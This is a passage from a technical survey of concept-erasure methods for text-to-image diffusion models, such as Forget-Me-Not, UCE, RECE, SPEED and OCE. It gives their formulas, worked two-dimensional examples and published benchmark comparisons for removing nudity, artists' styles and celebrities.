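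Forget-Me-Not has an optional first stage, concept inversion, for targets that are hard to name, such as a style that the editor knows only from a picture. This stage uses textual inversion, which searches for a new token embedding that makes the model reproduce a given set of images. Forget-Me-Not then lowers the attention to this learned token instead of to ordinary words. Concept inversion sometimes helped even when the target had a name. When the target was Musk, for example, pictures kept more of their original poses and details. But it failed for "airplane", even though the method worked with the plain word. Zhang and colleagues suspect that suppressing those particular learned tokens quickly damages the model's ability to generate images at all.

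Zhang and colleagues also compared training the whole U-Net with training only its cross-attention layers. Both could remove a concept, but training the whole U-Net broke the model in fewer steps, and with "broccoli" the model collapsed before the concept was gone. Training only the cross-attention layers is safer, as it was for removing artists' styles in ESD.

The workshop version adds a second loss, which does specify a replacement. The program generates a picture of the concept, $x_0$, and a counterpart, $\tilde{x}_0$, with the attention to the concept set to zero. It adds noise to the first picture to get $x_t$, lets the denoiser predict that noise, and uses the prediction to estimate the clean picture:

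$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}=\text{MSE}(\hat{x}_0,\tilde{x}_0).$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal left at step $t$, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The two pictures have similar backgrounds and minor details, so this "visual denoising" loss concentrates on the concept itself. An editor can use either loss or both.

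People who test Forget-Me-Not with the public code are probably testing only the first loss. According to the record of *Forget-Me-Not* (2023) in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code had last changed in July 2023 as of March 2025.

### Where the attention goes instead

Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and training cuts the first to 0.05. The weights sum to one, so if the other two tokens' scores stay the same, their weights rise in proportion to 0.57 and 0.38. The layer's output then comes almost entirely from those two tokens. Training may also change their scores, though, and the attention re-steering loss doesn't control how they split the remaining weight.

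Zhang and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage. They argue that methods like Concept Ablation overwrite the model's knowledge with something the user has chosen arbitrarily, whereas Forget-Me-Not lets the model fall back on what it learned in pretraining. They call the result the "natural fallback". They add that a suitable anchor is hard to find for abstract concepts.

Zhang and colleagues' best example is the French horn, which ESD could remove only by badly damaging other objects. They erased it with three methods and then prompted each edited model for a violin. ESD had damaged the violin too. For Concept Ablation they used the anchor "instrument", but Stable Diffusion mostly draws violins for that word, so the French horn merged with the violin. Forget-Me-Not removed the horn and left the violin recognisable. This is one figure with one choice of anchor, and "brass instrument"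 might have worked better, but it does show that an anchor can carry associations the editor didn't expect.

Later work partly supports the objection. In *Set You Straight*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) say that anchors are chosen largely by rules of thumb. In their example, redirecting "cat" to "forest" works in simple pictures but makes complex scenes incoherent. They also warn that methods without an anchor can produce visual artefacts or unintended content, but their explanation concerns training that pushes the model away from a concept, which Forget-Me-Not doesn't do. They cite Forget-Me-Not among the anchor-based methods, a label that fits its visual denoising loss, where the model generates its own anchor, better than its attention re-steering.

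The natural fallback is most useful when a prompt has several meanings and one dominates, a use Zhang and colleagues call "concept correction". The prompt "James Bond" mostly produced Daniel Craig, and after they erased him from it, other Bond actors appeared. Erasing the actress Liu Yifei changed the posters for "Mulan", and erasing the Apple brand made "apple shape" produce the fruit. "A photo of a mango" produced dogs, presumably because people name their pets Mango. The negative prompts "dog" and "animal" still left dogs or cats, but Forget-Me-Not brought back the fruit. In all these cases the editor wants whatever the model would draw next, which an anchor would override.

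The same freedom is a drawback for safety. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and showed four before-and-after pairs of pictures. A naked man became a group of smiling women, another picture lost its person, and the last two showed clothed people. All four results are safe, but nobody could have predicted them from the loss. An operator who needs the rest of the scene to stay as the user described it would have to check the outputs, and could correct a bad replacement only by training again with different settings.

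### The end-of-text token

The fallback also depends on what information the remaining tokens contain about the concept. Even with no attention to "Elon Musk", the model drew a middle-aged man rather than a woman. Forget-Me-Not attributes this to every token in the text encoder sharing information with every other, which isn't quite right, because CLIP's causal mask lets each token receive information only from earlier ones. The words "a photo of" come before his name and contain nothing about him, so any remaining trace of him in the prompt vectors must be in the end-of-text markers. The fallback may therefore partly reflect a blurred version of the name, as well as what the model learned in pretraining.

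Several experiments on Stable Diffusion suggest that these markers matter a great deal. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) used the prompt "a man without glasses", which usually produces a man with glasses. The glasses remained when they set either the vector for "glasses" or all the end-of-text vectors to zero. Removing both got rid of the glasses, but often caused other unwanted changes to the picture. This means that either the word or the markers can carry the concept alone. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) replaced either the content words or the end marker with zeros or random noise, and concluded that the marker has the larger influence.

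A test by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, is closer to what Forget-Me-Not does, because it acts on attention. They used prompts for a man or woman "without clothes" and zeroed the attention paid to the end markers. The model drew people in clothes when all the markers were suppressed, but nudity returned when just one or two were left active.

This is a serious problem for a loss that covers only the concept's words, since some of the attention it takes from them can shift to the end-of-text markers. The public code has an option to add the end-of-text token to the loss. In their notes, Zhang and colleagues describe it as a single token, though a short prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 70 such markers. Including one may be enough, because the markers' vectors are nearly identical and a change that lowers the attention to one should lower it for the rest. But the markers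 also summarise the rest of the prompt, so suppressing them could make the model less responsive to prompts in general. The notes don't include results with and without the option.

Shifting the attention to the start marker would be safer. The marker comes before every word, so its vector is the same for all prompts and contains no information about the target. However, the loss does not steer attention there.

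### The authors' experiments

Forget-Me-Not's main claimed advantage is speed. Zhang and colleagues report that it can erase a concept such as Musk in as few as 35 optimisation steps, or about 30 seconds, compared with 1,000 steps for ESD. Other concepts may take longer. Their comparison of trainable layers runs to 350 steps for "broccoli" and 550 for Van Gogh, which would take about five and eight minutes at the same rate. Concept inversion adds a fixed amount of time.

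The editor also has to judge by eye when to stop, because the preprint's algorithm repeats "until concept forgotten". The notes on the code recommend tuning the number of steps and the learning rate, and warn that the best values vary by concept. Both versions of the paper list this manual work as a limitation, along with difficulty in erasing abstract concepts. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adds that every new concept needs its own fine-tuning, which makes long or growing lists impractical. However, Zhang and colleagues did erase two people, Musk and Taylor Swift, from one model.

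The preprint introduced ConceptBench as a source of test cases. It is a collection of concepts with images from LAION, the public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. The "identity" category covers people, film and cartoon franchises, animal breeds and brands; "object" covers broader classes such as dogs, boats and bananas; and "style" includes Van Gogh, pixel art and neon. The collection contains both "corgi" and "dog", so researchers can check whether erasing a breed harms the wider class. The workshop version no longer mentions ConceptBench.

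Zhang and colleagues also proposed the Memorization Score (M-Score). They take a few images of the concept and use textual inversion to find the embedding that best reproduces them, once with the original model and once with the edited one. The M-Score is the cosine similarity between the text encoder's output for that embedding and its output for the concept's name. Textual inversion gives slightly different results each time, so they average five runs. A lower score after editing means the embedding that reproduces the images has moved away from the name. The workshop paper also reports the CLIP score, without the usual multiplication by 100.

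| Concept | M-Score before | M-Score after | Fall in M-Score | CLIP score before | CLIP score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.916 | 0.684 | 0.232 | 0.274 | 0.233 |
| Apple | 0.696 | 0.493 | 0.203 | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| Google | 0.940 | 0.811 | 0.129 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| Elon Musk | 0.943 | 0.848 | 0.095 | 0.308 | 0.285 |
| Zebra | 0.972 | 0.899 | 0.073 | 0.312 | 0.310 |
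| Horse | 0.877 | 0.808 | 0.069 | 0.275 | 0.266 |

Every score fell, but it is unclear how large a fall counts as success. The zebra's M-Score after erasure, 0.899, is higher than the horse's before any edit. Zhang and colleagues want the CLIP score to fall only a little, since a model that has forgotten corgis should still draw a dog. The zebra's CLIP score hardly changed, but this could mean either that the model drew something similar or that it still drew zebras.

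A more serious problem with the M-Score is that it can fall even when the edited model can still draw Musk. This happens if textual inversion finds an embedding that reproduces his face but lies far from his name. The score therefore measures the link between a name and a set of pictures. Breaking that link fits the preprint's definition of forgetting, which is to disentangle a concept's prompts from its visual content, but it is much weaker than removing the concept from the model.

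The evidence on neighbouring concepts consists mostly of sample pictures. After erasing Musk and Swift, Zhang and colleagues generated pictures of a man, a woman, Bill Gates and Emma Watson. The pictures looked good, but the pose and style changed slightly for the man and Gates. They infer that the edit affects close neighbours more than distant concepts. When they erased Picasso's or Van Gogh's style, a new painting style appeared in its place. The M-Score table covers only erased concepts, so it does not support the preprint's claim that other concepts keep their quality.

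The nudity test is even narrower. Zhang and colleagues generated eight images with the prompt "a photo of naked", trained on them, and tested the same prompt. They didn't count how often a detector still found nudity, or try synonyms or the implicit prompts in I2P. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) predicts that methods of this type will fail on similar or adversarial prompts, because the attention they change depends on the wording. When Huang and colleagues ran I2P's nudity prompts through a Forget-Me-Not model, 47% of the images still counted as unsafe. The model's FID on everyday captions was 113.33, compared with 68.58 for the unedited model.

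## UCE: rewriting the text projections with a formula

Forget-Me-Not lowers the attention to a word but largely leaves the word's value unchanged. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), changes both by recomputing the matrices that turn prompt vectors into keys and values. The target concept's words then produce the keys and values of some harmless text. The editor lists the concepts to change and the concepts to keep, and a formula gives the new weights without images or a training loop.

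### The objective and its solution

Let $W_{\text{old}}$ be one of the projection matrices, $W_K$ or $W_V$, in one cross-attention layer. The set $E$ holds the vectors $c_i$ of the concepts to edit, and the preservation set $P$ holds the vectors $c_j$ of the concepts that should stay as they are. For each concept in $E$, the editor chooses a desired output $v_i^*$. UCE then looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

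$$L(W)=\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2.$$

The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their desired outputs, and the second measures how far the preserved concepts have moved. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to a set of points, so it has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

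$$\sum_{c_i\in E}(Wc_i-v_i^*)\,c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}(Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j)\,c_j^{\top}=0.$$

Collecting the terms with $W$ on one side and multiplying by an inverse matrix gives

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)M^{-1},\qquad M=\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}.$$

$M$ depends only on the text vectors, so it is the same for every layer. A program can invert this 768 by 768 matrix once and use the result for all the key and value projections, which make up 2.23% of the U-Net's weights. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, timed a UCE edit at 1.2 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 3,720 seconds for ESD.

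The inverse exists only if $M$ has full rank, so the vectors in the two lists must together span all 768 dimensions. Each concept adds at most one to the rank, so fewer than 768 concepts are not enough. UCE therefore adds the coordinate directions of the embedding space to the preservation set. With a weight $\lambda$ on these directions, this adds $\lambda I$ to $M$ and $\lambda W_{\text{old}}$ to the bracket in front of it. This is equivalent to adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$ to the objective. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which turns UCE into an iterative edit that produces a sparse matrix, notes that the penalty both makes $M$ invertible and helps to preserve concepts. However, the penalty also keeps the edited concepts from quite reaching their desired outputs.

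When a name has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the last token of the replacement. The name's last token also carries information from the earlier ones.

### Erasing and moderating

The kind of edit depends only on the choice of $v^*$. To erase an artist's style, UCE sets $v^*=W_{\text{old}}c_*$, where $c_*$ is the vector of an anchor such as "art". UCE edits both the key and value projections this way, so the image features attend to the artist's name roughly where they would have attended to "art", and receive what "art" would have contributed.

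For sensitive content such as nudity, Gandikota and colleagues use the empty prompt instead, with $v^*=W_{\text{old}}c_0$, and call this moderation. The word "nudity" then has about the same effect as no text, and the editor doesn't have to choose a harmless replacement. The same formula can also reduce bias. For a profession such as "doctor", UCE adds weighted attribute vectors such as "female" to the desired output and adjusts the weights until the people in the generated images match the intended proportions.

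UCE can combine these edits in a single calculation because they differ only in their desired outputs. It matches only the anchor's keys and values, whereas Concept Ablation matches the anchor's noise prediction.

### TIME and MEMIT as special cases

UCE generalises an earlier method called TIME, from *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). TIME changes what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something open. For example, an editor could map "a pack of roses" to "a pack of blue roses", so that the model no longer assumes that roses are red. Its solution is

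$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\lambda W_{\text{old}}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

TIME's formula is the UCE formula with only the coordinate directions in the preservation set, so it resists change equally in every direction and can't give particular concepts extra protection. Gandikota and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes doctors female and also affects teachers. The TIME paper left editing many facts at once to future work.

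The second special case is MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced for changing facts in language models. The connection is easiest to see when UCE's solution gives the change in the weights, $\Delta W=W-W_{\text{old}}$. The preserved terms in the bracket cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta W=\sum_{c_i\in E}(v_i^*-W_{\text{old}}c_i)\,c_i^{\top}M^{-1}.$$

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives MEMIT's update for a layer in the same form as UCE's. MEMIT's update uses a matrix $C$, computed from the inputs the layer already receives, instead of UCE's sum over preserved concepts. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), MEMIT's objective preserves a random sample of existing associations, whereas someone using UCE can choose which concepts to protect.

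The equivalence covers only this step. MEMIT also uses gradient descent to find its desired outputs and spreads each change over several layers. UCE takes its desired outputs directly from the text vectors and solves for each matrix separately.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that prompt vectors have only two components and that $W_{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, so that every vector's output is at first the vector itself. The target is $c=(1,0)$, the anchor is $(0,1)$, and the preservation set contains only $p=(0.6,0.8)$. These two vectors already span the plane, so UCE needs no extra term. The two formulas give

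$$W_{\text{UCE}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{TIME}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\quad(\lambda=1).$$

The table applies both matrices to the target, to $p$ and to three vectors that the editor didn't list.

| Vector | Output with UCE | Output with TIME |
|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Preserved (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) |
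| Unlisted neighbour (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) | (0.4, 1) |
| Unlisted neighbour (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.45, 0.65) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Anchor (0, 1), also unlisted | (0.75, 0.25) | (0, 1) |

UCE meets both demands exactly, moving the target all the way to the anchor and keeping $p$ where it was. TIME moves the target only halfway and also shifts $p$. But UCE has no such advantage for unlisted vectors. The neighbour at $(0.8,0.6)$ moves 35% as far as the target, while the one at $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is just as similar to the target, moves 125% as far. The anchor itself moves three quarters of the way towards the target's old output, so a prompt for plain "art" would start to bring back the erased style.

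Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, derive the general rule behind these numbers. (This is a different group from the one behind Forget-Me-Not.) When there is one target $c$, the output for any other vector $x$ becomes

$$Wx=W_{\text{old}}x+t(x)\,(v^*-W_{\text{old}}c),\qquad t(x)=c^{\top}M^{-1}x.$$

Every vector shifts along the same line as the target, by an amount proportional to $t(x)$. In the example, listing $p$ makes $t(p)$ zero. But because $t$ is linear, forcing it to zero at $p$ also changes its value elsewhere, sometimes for the worse.

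The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem, because the target and $p$ take up both dimensions. A penalty also reduces the problem. With $\lambda=0.1$, the target moves 87% of the way, $p$ moves by 7% of the full distance, and the anchor moves by 56%. The example still shows that an editor should list the anchor and the target's closest neighbours, and that good results on listed concepts are no evidence that unlisted ones are safe.

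Upman et al. (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, likewise object that such edits depend on an explicit preservation set or penalty. Their alternative, CARE, leaves the weights unchanged and removes a target direction from the values during generation. However, the editor still has to specify a set of concepts to retain, which CARE uses to choose that direction.

### The authors' experiments

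Gandikota and colleagues repeated ESD's Imagenette test, again erasing one class at a time.

| Model | Accuracy on the erased class | Accuracy on the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ESD-u | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% |

UCE did better on both measures, by a wide margin in some of ESD's worst cases. It reduced accuracy on churches to 8.4%, compared with 54.2% for ESD-u. After the French horn was erased, accuracy on the other classes was 77.0% with UCE and 49.4% with ESD-u. Garbage trucks were the only class that ESD-u removed more fully, with accuracy of 10.4%, compared with 14.8% for UCE. When Gandikota and colleagues erased all ten classes in one edit, average accuracy fell to 4.0%, while the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.32 to 31.02.

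They ran this test without listing any concepts to preserve, and they say that UCE without a preservation set reduces to TIME. The result is therefore good evidence for closed-form edits in general, but it provides little evidence about the preservation term that distinguishes UCE from TIME.

Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test with different anchors and stricter scoring that merged near-identical labels such as "cassette player" and "tape player". Erased objects remained recognisable in 7.8% of images with UCE and 7.2% with ESD. UCE still did much less harm to the other classes, whose recognition fell by 6.7 points, compared with 19.5 for ESD. Two classes did much worse than UCE's average. Golf balls, with "sphere" as the anchor, remained recognisable in 56% of images, and erasing "cassette player" lowered recognition of the other classes by 20.8 points. The anchor alone can't explain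 the golf ball result, because Zhang and colleagues' own closed-form method used the same anchors and removed golf balls completely.

UCE removed nudity less thoroughly than ESD-u but had milder side effects. On the I2P prompts, it reduced the number of images with detected nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. Gandikota and colleagues say UCE performed about as well as ESD-x, which they expected because both edit only cross-attention. They then measured the side effects on COCO captions.

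| Model after erasing "nudity" | LPIPS from the original's output | CLIP score | FID from the original's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31.32 | – |
| ESD-u | 0.23 | 30.45 | 3.73 |
| ESD-x | 0.18 | 30.81 | 2.33 |
| UCE | 0.12 | 31.26 | 1.82 |

The comparison with ESD-x is the fairest because the two edits removed similar amounts of nudity. In that comparison, UCE changed everyday pictures less. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) also found little damage, with FID rising from 14.23 to 14.55 after the edit, but UCE's FID was much worse in another later test.

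The reported reductions in nudity vary between papers. The ESD paper reported a reduction of 83% for ESD-u, well above the 64% here. Gong and colleagues counted 646 exposed body parts in images from the original model, 186 with UCE and 121 with ESD-u, reductions of 71% and 81%. ESD-u removed a large majority of the nudity in all three tests, and it removed more than UCE in the two tests that included both.

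Gong and colleagues also counted male and female nudity separately. UCE removed 82% of the female body parts (from 204 to 37) but only 52% of the male ones (from 56 to 27). They attribute this difference to the word "nudity" itself. When they prompted the original model with it, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. An edit that starts from a name removes what the model associates with that name, which may be narrower than what the editor intended.

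### How many concepts one edit can remove

Gandikota and colleagues present editing many concepts at once as one of UCE's main advantages. To test its limits, they took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and put the rest in the preservation set. They then measured the effect on everyday COCO pictures.

| Artists erased | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 14.49 | 31.32 | – |
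| 1 | 14.37 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 14.30 | 31.25 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 15.56 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* concludes that UCE can erase up to 100 artists before it damages the model. That is reasonable if damage means pictures that are poor or don't fit their captions. But the pictures had already changed a good deal by then, with an LPIPS of 0.30, compared with 0.23 when ESD-u erased nudity.

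The model collapses somewhere between 100 and 500 erased artists. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that it needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. The geometry of the edit could also explain the collapse. The names of 500 artists can span up to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the edit redirects everything in those dimensions towards the anchor. Words such as "kitchen" or "bus" must then have large components there too. With 1,000 artists, the names outnumber the dimensions, so the formula can no longer meet every constraint exactly. The test makes the cause harder to isolate because each erased artist is removed from the list of artists to preserve, which is empty once all 1,000 are erased.

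In a separate test, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, varied only the preservation set, and checked the styles of 100 other artists who were on neither the erasure list nor the preservation list. Those styles stayed nearly unchanged only when the preservation set contained at least 500 artists. A long preservation list can therefore protect unlisted concepts of the same kind, presumably because their vectors lie close to combinations of the listed ones.

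The scaling table doesn't measure whether the artists' styles had gone, and the paper's only evidence for that is sample pictures. Saha and colleagues later used a style classifier on images prompted with Van Gogh's name. It recognised his style in 76% of images from the original model, 65% after the UCE edit and 2% after ESD. The paper's comparison with other methods at large numbers of artists also needs careful reading, because Gandikota and colleagues limited ESD to 1,000 training steps in total, however many artists it had to erase. They set the limit because longer training damaged the model, but with 100 artists it leaves about ten steps for each.

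### RECE: finding the vector that brings the concept back

UCE changes the output for one vector, but other vectors may now produce the old output and so still give the model the erased signal. In the two-dimensional example, the edited matrix sends $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac43)$ to $(1,0)$, which was the target's output before the edit.

RECE, the method that Gong and colleagues built on UCE, searches for such inputs and erases them too. If $c$ is the vector for "nudity", it looks for the vector $c'$ that makes the edited projections imitate what the original ones did with $c$:

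$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c'\rVert^2.$$

The sum runs over all the key and value projections. This is another least-squares problem, with the solution

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c.$$

Gong and colleagues found that a UCE model generated landscapes and other unrelated images when prompted with "nudity", but generated nudes again when given $c'$ instead. RECE adds $c'$ to the concepts to erase, applies the UCE formula, derives a new $c'$ from the edited model, and repeats. For nudity, they stopped after three rounds because the vectors derived after that no longer produced nudity, and erasing them would only have harmed the model.

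The penalty on the length of $c'$ keeps each further edit small, because erasing a vector of zeros would change nothing. Without the penalty, the model could no longer draw good pictures of unrelated things.

RECE reduced the count of exposed body parts from UCE's 186 to 66 and took 3.4 seconds. FID, measured against the original model's pictures, rose from 1.82 to 2.82. When Van Gogh's style was erased, the average LPIPS on his pictures and on other artists' was 0.31 and 0.08 for RECE, 0.25 and 0.05 for UCE, and 0.40 and 0.26 for ESD-x. Both closed-form edits changed other artists' pictures little, and RECE changed Van Gogh's more than UCE did.

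Some prompts can still restore the concept after the repeated search. Gong and colleagues attacked the edited models with UnlearnDiff, which uses a model's weights to construct such prompts. It succeeded with 65% of its test prompts against RECE and 80% against UCE. RECE searches for one vector per round and doesn't check which prompts the text encoder can turn into similar vectors.

### SPEED: allowing no change to listed concepts

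RECE makes the erasure more thorough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, address the other half of the objective, the preserved concepts. UCE only penalises changes to them, so the errors can build up as an editor adds targets. SPEED rules such changes out by requiring that

$$\Delta W\,C_0=0,$$

where the columns of $C_0$ are the vectors of the preserved concepts. To enforce this, it finds all the directions at right angles to every preserved vector, known as the null space, and allows the update to act only on the part of a vector that lies there.

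In the two-dimensional example, UCE leaves $p$ exactly in place, and SPEED's constraint leads to the same matrix. Li and colleagues' claim that least squares always leaves some preservation error therefore needs qualification. The two methods give different results when the lists contain more concepts than the vectors have dimensions, or when a penalty $\lambda$ pulls the solution towards a compromise. Realistic edits usually meet at least one of these conditions.

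An exact constraint also has a price. Each independent concept in the preservation set removes one dimension from the null space, so a long list leaves little room for the edit. An earlier null-space method for language models, AlphaEdit, deals with this by treating small effects as zero, which lets errors back in. SPEED instead chooses its list more carefully, in three steps:

- It calculates how far an unconstrained edit would move each concept on the list, and drops those that would move less than average.
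- It adds slightly altered copies of the remaining concepts, varied in directions that the projection matrix hardly responds to, so that the copies still mean roughly the same thing.
- It holds the start marker and the empty prompt exactly fixed, because every generation uses them.

The benefit is clearest for concepts similar to the erased one. After erasing Van Gogh, Li and colleagues compared pictures in Monet's style with those from the original model and found an FID of 16.85 for SPEED and 40.49 for UCE. When they increased the number of erased cartoon characters from one to three, the FID for Pikachu, which they had not erased, rose from 16.81 to 21.40 with SPEED and from 19.06 to 29.20 with UCE.

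Even an exact constraint doesn't preserve a concept perfectly. Zhang and colleagues impose the same condition in their method, and the other Imagenette classes still lost 2.4 points on average. They explain that in a full prompt, the vector for "tench" also reflects the word's position and the words before it, so it differs from the one on the list.

A related limitation is that all these edits use only the text. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a prompt's keys and values stay the same throughout generation, while the output of cross-attention also depends on the developing image. Its method, CASE, therefore derives a closed-form edit from outputs recorded during denoising.

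### Orthogonal Concept Erasure: rotating the outputs

UCE, RECE and SPEED all add something to the old matrix. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that addition is the problem because it changes the directions of the matrix's columns, their lengths and the angles between them. They tested each property with the prompt "cat". Halving all the weights in the key and value projections had almost no effect on the cat. Rotating all the columns together changed what the model drew, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They concluded that direction encodes the meaning of a concept and that the angles between columns maintain general image quality.

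Their method, OCE, therefore multiplies the old matrix by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which can rotate or reflect vectors but can't alter lengths or angles. In its basic form, the objective is

$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert QWC_1-WC_*\rVert^2+\lVert QWC_0-WC_0\rVert^2,$$

where $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$ hold the vectors of the targets, anchors and preserved concepts. This is known as the Procrustes problem, and it also has an exact solution. Let $A=[WC_1,WC_0]$ and $B=[WC_*,WC_0]$. If the singular value decomposition of $BA^{\top}$ is $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, then $Q=UV^{\top}$.

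Keeping all angles fixed is a strong restriction. In the two-dimensional example, the preserved vector $p$ is closer to the anchor than to the target, so no orthogonal matrix can move the target onto the anchor and leave $p$ unchanged. The best compromise sends the target to about $(-0.14,0.99)$ and $p$ to $(0.71,0.71)$. An orthogonal matrix also can't map different vectors to the same one, so it can't map 100 celebrities onto the single anchor "person".

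Sun and colleagues acknowledge that several targets create conflicting demands, so OCE drops exact matching. Instead, it treats the targets' outputs as spanning one subspace and the anchors' outputs another, and rotates the first away from directions outside the second. The paper lists as a limitation that results may fall between concepts instead of matching a particular anchor. This matters less for removing a face than for replacing it with a chosen one.

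For preservation, OCE adds an average over all the tokens in 30,000 COCO captions, which an editor can compute once and reuse. Without this average, the FID after erasing 100 celebrities rose from 18.33 to 22.76 but accuracy on other celebrities hardly changed, so general vocabulary evidently needs its own protection.

### Results with up to 100 celebrities

Li et al. and Sun et al. each erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a face recogniser to check how often the model still drew the erased people and how often it correctly drew 100 others. The table gives the results for 100 erased celebrities. The FID columns compare COCO pictures with the original model's output.

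| Method | Erased people recognised (SPEED paper) | Others recognised (SPEED paper) | FID (SPEED paper) | Erased people recognised (OCE paper) | Others recognised (OCE paper) | FID (OCE paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.18% | 89.66% | – | 99.17% | 97.51% | – |
| UCE | 0.00% | 20.92% | 185.46 | 58.67% | 76.79% | 28.07 |
| RECE | 2.43% | 23.71% | 177.57 | 0.00% | 21.78% | 140.08 |
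| SPEED | 5.87% | 85.54% | 44.97 | 5.21% | 92.67% | 18.40 |
| OCE | – | – | – | 3.44% | 94.42% | 18.33 |

The two papers agree on RECE and SPEED. RECE destroys the model at this scale, which makes sense because each of its rounds adds more vectors to erase. SPEED removes nearly all the targets and keeps most of the other faces, and it took 5.0 seconds. MACE, a training-based method, took 1,736 seconds and left the erased people recognisable in 4.80% of images and the others in 80.20%. Sun and colleagues object that SPEED's time excludes preparing its preservation sets. They report 4.3 seconds for OCE, a figure that also excludes a calculation done in advance, though this takes only about three seconds.

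For UCE, the two papers report opposite failures. In Li and colleagues' test, UCE erased all its targets but badly damaged the model. Even with ten celebrities erased, only 71.19% of the others were recognisable. In Sun and colleagues' test, UCE worked well for ten celebrities, with 2.45% of the erased people and 90.89% of the others recognised, but it became less able to remove its targets as their number grew. The tests used the same base model and recogniser, and Sun and colleagues say they followed SPEED's procedure. The most likely explanation is a difference in the preservation set or in the weight of the penalty. A light penalty lets the edit erase its targets even if this damages the rest of the model, while a heavy one protects the model but leaves the targets only partly erased. UCE's own test with 100 artists showed neither failure on everyday pictures, but it had 900 other artists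 in the preservation set.

OCE leads SPEED by only 1.8 points on the erased celebrities and by about the same on the others. Both are clearly better than UCE on both tests at this scale. The order is different for nudity. On I2P prompts, Sun and colleagues found unsafe images at rates of 0.52 for the original model, 0.24 for UCE, 0.20 for SPEED, 0.14 for RECE and 0.11 for OCE. SPEED's strict protection of other concepts helps a lot with a long list of names, but it made little difference to a single concept that users can reach through many different words. When Sun and colleagues added RECE's search for returning vectors to OCE, the rate fell to 0.05.

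## Diff-QuickFix: tracing a concept to the text encoder and editing it there

Diff-QuickFix edits the text encoder, which produces the prompt vectors, whereas UCE and its successors change how the denoiser uses those vectors. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) chose the encoder after testing which layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can make a concept appear in the image.

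### How causal tracing works

Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's input and then repairs one internal layer at a time. It needs three kinds of run:

1. **Clean run.** The model generates a picture from an ordinary prompt, such as "airplane in the style of van gogh", and the program saves what each layer computes.
2. **Corrupted run.** The program adds random noise to the embeddings of the concept tokens, here "van gogh", and the picture no longer follows the prompt.
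3. **Restored run.** The concept tokens stay corrupted, but the program copies one layer's output from the clean run. If the style comes back, the layer counts as causal.

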